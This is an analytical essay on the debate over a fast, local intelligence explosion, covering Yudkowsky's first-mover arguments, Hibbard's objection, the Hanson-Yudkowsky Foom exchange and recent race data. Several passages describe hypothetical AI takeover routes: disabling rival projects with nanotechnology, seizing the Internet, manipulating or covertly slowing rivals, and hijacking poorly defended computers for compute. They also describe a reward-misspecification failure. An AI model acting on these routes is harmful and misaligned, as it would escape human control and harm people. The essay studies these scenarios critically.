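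The argument also assumes that people with similar brains are about equally difficult to match. This wasn't true in chess, where a program first beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, but a computer didn't defeat the world champion in a match until thirty years later. Human engineers made those improvements on much weaker hardware, and general intelligence may behave differently. Still, engineers can need decades to get from matching one person to matching another whose brain is only slightly different.

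A narrow range of human intelligence does not widen the gap between one project and the next. If every AI passes through that range in a month, an AI that enters it three years after another also leaves it three years after.

Yudkowsky had two further reasons for expecting a jump. Fairly steady selection pressure gradually enlarged the brains of human ancestors over millions of years, and then human achievements rose very sharply. By his figures, human brains are only three times as large as those of chimpanzees, with six times as much prefrontal cortex. So an AI's effectiveness might also jump while human programmers improve it gradually. However, like his earlier comparison with Neanderthals, this argument leaves out the tens of thousands of years that people spent accumulating knowledge. It is better evidence for a threshold than for how quickly an AI would rise above it.

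The other reason was that a promising demonstration might attract $100 million in investment and so give the AI a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that this would make it anywhere near a thousand times as intelligent, but he had no way to calculate the effect. The investment could produce a large jump before the AI had improved itself at all, and give a lead to whichever project investors preferred. It could equally produce several large projects, since investors who see a successful demonstration often fund competing projects.

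### Why he assumed large jumps

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could jump by an arbitrarily large amount. The assumption was conservative, it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand, and he thought such jumps were probable.

Only the last of these is a prediction. An engineer may be right to design a bridge for a flood that will probably never come. Yudkowsky kept the cautious assumption separate from his forecast when he asked readers to concede that a sharp leap was possible "for all we know", adding in brackets that he also considered it probable. A reader who accepts only that a leap is possible can still agree that researchers should work in advance on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people however capable it becomes.

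The arguments above make a jump credible, but they don't show that it is the most likely outcome, because none of them gives the value of *k*, the time per improvement or the point at which returns diminish. Yudkowsky accepted that he had no precise theory, and he wanted plans that would still work if an AI stayed near human level for years.

Yudkowsky was more confident about what people could foresee after a jump in intelligence. He wrote that someone playing chess against a stronger opponent can't predict the moves but can predict that the opponent will win. This resolves the difficulty with his later remark about Deep Blue, which emphasized only the moves. It also makes the unpredictability claim depend on knowing what the AI is trying to do.

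### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized an earlier draft of the chapter, which Yudkowsky had circulated by June 2006. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans. They would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and later machines would treat human happiness as a reward.

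Yudkowsky gave an example of technical failure in which an AI learns what smiling faces look like and tries to produce more of them. It might also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing useful work for people, so its programmers would see nothing wrong in years of testing. Once it is superintelligent and has nanotechnology, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

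In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, with one algorithm. He regarded reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of satisfying them, and noted that Yudkowsky made the same separation. In their email exchange he also said that he had moved on from hard-wired recognition of emotions. His 2004 proposal had two layers. People's expressions of agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness, and the happiness it recognized would then reward its actions.

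Yudkowsky replied on June 12 that Hibbard could always appeal to some better implementation without specifying it. He wrote that, by that standard, he could claim Friendly AI needed only a computer program and call the question of which program to write an implementation issue. He thought Hibbard saw the theoretical problem as fairly easy and the main difficulty as political.

Hibbard was right that one crude classifier can't discredit the framework, but as Yudkowsky correctly argued, the framework doesn't solve the problem until somebody explains how the AI will learn the correct reward. The two-layer design is more specific, but it may only move the problem elsewhere, because a powerful AI could find ways to produce expressions of agreement that don't reflect what people want.

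The dispute was about goals, but the danger of the failure also depends on how fast the AI improves. If its abilities grow over twenty years, an early version might start holding photographs of smiling people up to its own camera, and its programmers could correct it. If it goes from laboratory assistant to superintelligence in a week, they may never see that early mistake. Hibbard's objection does not establish which of these will happen.

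### Three ways to be first

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky explicitly linked speed to a single decisive AI. He defined a *first-mover effect* as a situation in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold, and he described three versions of it.

- **Self-improvement.** After the first AI passes the point where its improvements sustain themselves, it becomes superintelligent within weeks. AI projects are so sparse that no other reaches this point before the first can overcome all opposition.
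- **Fast manufacturing.** Two AIs are almost level, but one develops nanotechnology six hours earlier and uses it to disable the other's research.
- **A unique resource.** The first AI to take over the Internet keeps it from the others, then slows rival projects by economic pressure, manipulation or secret action.

The first version contains the condition that Clemmensen and Bostrom left vague. If rival projects cross the threshold independently, at random times with an average gap of *m*, and the first AI needs time *T* to become able to stop them, the chance that no rival crosses the threshold during that time is e^(−*T*/*m*).

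| Time the first AI needs | One rival a year on average | One rival a month on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 96% | 63% |
| Three months | 78% | 5% |
| One year | 37% | almost 0% |

This argument supports a link between fast self-improvement and a single AI, because for a given gap between projects, faster self-improvement makes a single winner more likely. The outcome also depends heavily on the size of the gap. Projects that wait for the same new chip, or read the same published discovery, may all cross the threshold within days of one another. Yudkowsky did not estimate how far apart projects would be.

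The second version needs almost no lead, but it needs a technology that lets one side disarm the other within hours. The slower AI would also have to be unable to hide, copy itself or strike first. In the third version, the first AI wins by excluding others from something they need, such as the Internet, so it might win even if its intelligence grew slowly. But nobody can easily take exclusive control of the Internet while thousands of companies and governments own its parts.

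Yudkowsky also compared the first AI to the human species. Humans crossed the important thresholds slightly earlier than chimpanzees, their close relatives, and ended up with all the technology. The comparison shows that a small difference in ability can lead to a very large difference in power. But humans compete with one another, and no person or tribe gained control of all the others. By analogy, machines might overtake people without any one machine overtaking the rest.

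Yudkowsky's claim that the first AI would decide the outcome either way depends on two assumptions. A hostile first AI must be able to wipe out humanity, and a Friendly one must be able to protect it from later hostile AIs. The second assumption is more demanding. An AI that could design a deadly virus might still be unable to find every laboratory building another AI, in which case making the first one Friendly wouldn't be enough to protect humanity.

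### Strategies that depend on everyone

Yudkowsky used the first-mover effect to decide what people should do about AI. He sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A *unanimous* strategy fails if even a small group refuses to take part, and he considered such strategies unworkable. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most people, voters or countries to act, which may be possible after decades of political work. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. He thought raising $100 million was far easier than bringing about a global political change.

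A majoritarian strategy for AI might be a law that requires researchers to publish their safety methods and penalizes those whose machines cause damage. According to Yudkowsky, this works only if the first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can restrain a few hostile ones. If there is a first-mover effect, the law could work on almost every project and still fail, because the one exception might build the first AI.

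The first-mover effect also makes a local strategy possible. One team would need to build a Friendly AI only once, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt and before a less careful team built an AI. Without this effect, a single well-designed AI may become one of thousands, and the rules for the others will matter more.

So the choice between the strategies depends on the single-system claim as well as on speed. A conservative assumption is harder to identify here than in the design of an AI's goals, because planning for a decisive first AI could protect people if one appears but also gives every team that accepts the argument a reason to hurry. A team that rushes to finish six months earlier has that much less time to check the AI's goals, and Yudkowsky argues that it may not get a second attempt.

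## The 2008 debate over whether one project could pull ahead

By 2006 Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that improved itself fast enough would leave its rivals no time to catch up. In late 2008 Hanson challenged this in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material. "Foom" was their word for a jump, within weeks or hours, to an AI far smarter than anything else.

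Yudkowsky forecast a fast, local increase in capability. He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson had already published a model in which machines make the whole economy grow about ten times faster, so he accepted that change could be rapid but doubted that one small project could keep the gains.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main advances to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

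Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was far ahead of everyone else and was working on the same kind of feedback as UberTool. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and Hanson saw no sign that its tools had made it radically productive, even at improving tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

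This argument was new for Hanson, who in 1998 had asked why faster computers should speed up research so much. Now he asked why the gains should stay inside one team. But Engelbart's team is a single case, and the fact that it ran out of money is weak evidence about what it could have done with more funding.

Yudkowsky's answer relied on his 2006 distinction between improving one's knowledge and improving one's mind. A better mouse did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, but an AI that invents a better way to store memories can rewrite its own code to use that method.

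### When the winner's lead is large

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor outdoes the others. Leads grow when earlier wins help with later ones, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when someone can easily seize a valuable resource. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The two men therefore disagreed mostly about which factors would matter most.

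One item on the list, the number of competitors, tends to put the best project further above the average but closer to the runner-up as it grows. If the ability of projects follows a bell curve, the better of two projects is on average 1.13 standard deviations ahead of the other. The best of ten is on average 1.54 above the mean but only 0.54 ahead of the runner-up. With many competitors, somebody is usually close behind the leader, unless success depends on one discovery that the rest have missed.

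Hanson thought leads had become smaller over history. One form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less inequality among competitors. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which he considered a good sign for the future.

### Whether intelligence is mostly content

Hanson had another reason to doubt that one team could succeed alone. He thought an intelligent machine would need an enormous amount of knowledge, more than a small group could produce. He took this view partly from Lenat, who had concluded from his work on Eurisko that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat's later project, Cyc, had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand so that many programs could eventually use it. If clever design matters less than accumulated knowledge, an AI gains less by redesigning itself.

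Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that a chess program would play just as well, but most of Cyc would become meaningless. Hanson replied that a person whose every word became a random label couldn't hold a conversation either, so the test was a poor way to detect knowledge.

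In February 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. A city works well only if people get many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one team build a metropolis that outcompetes all the others. He thought minds also have so many interdependent parts that they improve best gradually.

Some of this has held up poorly as AI has developed. Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. That now looks much too confident, because language models learned from data, not from facts that people entered by hand. But much of the data was text that people had written, and Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew. He was largely right about the need for content and wrong about how hard it would be for a machine to absorb it.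 Since much of that text is public, no single project has a monopoly on it.

### Flatline or explosion

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December, Yudkowsky asked what happens when an AI uses its discoveries to redesign its own mind. He expected its progress either to stall quickly or to explode.

Yudkowsky argued that AI progress would continue at a pace people could follow only if the returns on self-improvement diminished at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole.

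The keyhole was Yudkowsky's main addition, and most of his supporting material was old. The self-optimizing compiler and Eurisko came from his plan of 2000, and the nuclear pile and the chimpanzee comparison came from his 2006 chapter. He also quoted his 1996 question about what happens when computers do the research, which he now called "horrifyingly naive", though he kept its point about feedback.

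A simple equation suggests that a soft takeoff is possible under a wider range of returns than Yudkowsky thought. Let *y* be the AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose it grows at a rate of 0.1 × *y*^*p* per year. Returns diminish if *p* is below 1 and increase if it is above 1.

| *p* | Ability after 50 years | Ability after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | infinite |

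None of these AIs stalls or explodes within weeks, and people would have decades to respond to any of them. If the starting rate is 0.1 per day, the same growth takes days instead of years. The starting rate therefore matters as much as the shape of the curve, and Yudkowsky's argument about feedback doesn't establish that rate.

Readers raised similar objections to his next post. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that no mathematics could predict the course of the rise in detail. A commenter named Phil asked how he could then rule out six months but not a day. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a target is without predicting an object's exact path. He argued that the speeds that suit human beings are a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably miss them. Phil replied that an AI starts out tied to human timescales, because people do all the early work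 and continue to build its parts afterwards. This is a good reason to expect a slow start, though not necessarily a slow finish.

*Hard Takeoff* also describes how an AI could suddenly start improving faster without becoming any cleverer. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but it takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. The planned improvements would then take five years, and each later one would also benefit from the extra hardware.

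The 2006 chapter had already described the Internet as a resource that the first AI could keep from its rivals. In 2008 Yudkowsky added that an AI might rent the extra computers. Renting is more plausible than theft on that scale, but it supports the single-system claim less, because competitors can rent computers too.

Yudkowsky also answered the objection that the rest of the world will always outweigh one project. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. A single large mind might likewise outdo a crowd of small ones that communicate slowly. Solomonoff had made much the same point about large machines in 1985. The comparison is imperfect because human brains also differ in design, and Yudkowsky thought the better design almost certainly mattered more than the size.

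### Why improvements might stay in one machine

On 3 December, Yudkowsky addressed locality directly in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He described Hanson's scenario as he understood it, warning that he might have it wrong. In that scenario, many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the economy of AIs and their owners speeds up as a whole.

He doubted that such specialists could exist. Human-level biological research draws on so many abilities that a machine capable of it could learn many other jobs. He compared expecting otherwise to expecting a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

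Yudkowsky's more original argument was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two copies of the same program that each see an apple for the first time may store the idea in different internal forms. Programs with different designs would have even more trouble, so each would usually find it easier to learn from raw data. Improvements to code would be equally hard to transfer. An AI that could understand and adapt a rival's improvement would already be capable of AI research, and by then, he thought, the intelligence explosion would probably have started somewhere.

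This last step leaves out the human engineers, who can read about a method that works in one system and rewrite it for another, even if neither system could understand the other's code. Yudkowsky observed that only a few algorithms spread widely this way, but a few could be enough if they were the important ones.

Hanson answered three days later in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually appear in many forms and then converge on a few, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Yudkowsky had judged compatibility by the projects he saw at conferences on general AI, but Hanson thought visionaries were always incompatible with one another, whereas commercial developers try hard to match standards. So far Hanson has been closer to the truth, since most leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer.

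Yudkowsky replied that even if Hanson was right about sharing, AIs might pass improvements to one another but nobody could install them in a human brain. People would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology while its neighbors advance. They could therefore lose control of the future even if the single-system claim was false.

Hanson and Yudkowsky may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different machines. Hanson expected uploads, or "ems", to arrive before other human-level AI. James Miller, who wrote a guest post for the debate, suggested in a comment on *Singletons Rule OK* that Hanson was describing the period after the first ems, and Yudkowsky the period around a later singularity. If the gap between those periods is long, both could be right. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than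 uploading, which makes Hanson's version less relevant, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has taken over from him in arguing for gradual change.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2013

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the question of whether one project could pull ahead, with a puzzle that favors Hanson. If knowledge leads to more knowledge, the most advanced country should pull further ahead. Yet China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent. A country that is behind can easily import knowledge from others. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether one AI pulls ahead therefore depends on whether its improvements spread to its competitors.

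He described two extreme cases:

| | One AI pulls ahead | Many AIs advance together |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely |
| Research | Leading projects keep it secret | Developers publish or sell it |
| Projects | Few | Very many |
| Main source of progress | The AI's changes to itself | The whole economy of AIs |
| Late stage | A sharp spike widens a small lead | Followers keep catching up |

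The conditions in different rows don't have to occur together, so a world with similar designs might still have only a few secretive projects. But Yudkowsky thought that large enough returns on self-improvement would override everything else. He gave an example that he admitted was too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it. A rival isn't likely to find the trick in the same five seconds.

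In his more moderate case, the nearest competitor is seven days behind, and a late spike in ability makes that lead large enough for the leader to shut its rivals down. If ability were doubling every day by then, a week's lead would make the leader 128 times as capable as its nearest competitor.

Yudkowsky still leaned toward a single AI, mostly because he expected large returns, but he moved closer to Hanson's view on compatibility. Open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's argument, had persuaded him that the outcome with many AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He also thought policy might decide the matter, for example if a careful project received enough money and talent to build a lead. Such a project would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to hold its AI back from changes that it couldn't yet show to be safe.

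He had an opinion about local and distributed explosions, but he left the question open because he wanted a formal argument that outsiders could check. He proposed that researchers write down each position as a set of curves relating investment to improvement, discard the curves that don't fit history, and derive predictions from the rest. He expected even a good model to answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions. The paper sets out this program without completing it, so his opinion favoring the single-AI outcome still rests on an informal judgment about returns.

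### Garfinkel's criticism

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel used the debate as evidence about how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's views. He argued that Yudkowsky had been very confident that progress would be abrupt, concentrated in one place and possible without much computing power. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky hadn't justified this confidence and that events over the following decade had counted against him. He also cited Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time, so they are weaker evidence of his mature judgment than the debate is.

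Yudkowsky had drawn a different lesson from the same decade. He acknowledged that AI based on deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson, and he took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments require. This is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's argument about concentration, because AI can improve faster than anyone expected in several companies at once.

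### Close competition and faster research

The race has been close recently. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This is what we would expect from Hanson's argument about leaks and shared standards, and it is hard to reconcile with a small team quietly outgrowing the rest of the world at the present pace of research.

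But the figures come from a period when people still did much of the research. The effect of AI speeding up research depends on whether copying speeds up too. Suppose ability doubles every year and a follower is four months behind because it needs one month to find out what the leader did and three to reproduce it. Now suppose AI speeds up both companies' research equally, but finding out still takes a month.

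| Speed of research | Ability doubles every | Follower's delay | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 4 months | 1.26 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 weeks | 1.3 months | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 4 days | 1.03 months | about 380 times |

If followers' discovery of the leader's methods speeds up as much as everything else, the leader's advantage stays at 1.26 times however fast research gets. A follower's AI might discover them that quickly by inferring them from the leader's products. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own research and releasing nothing until it was far ahead, as UberTool planned to do.
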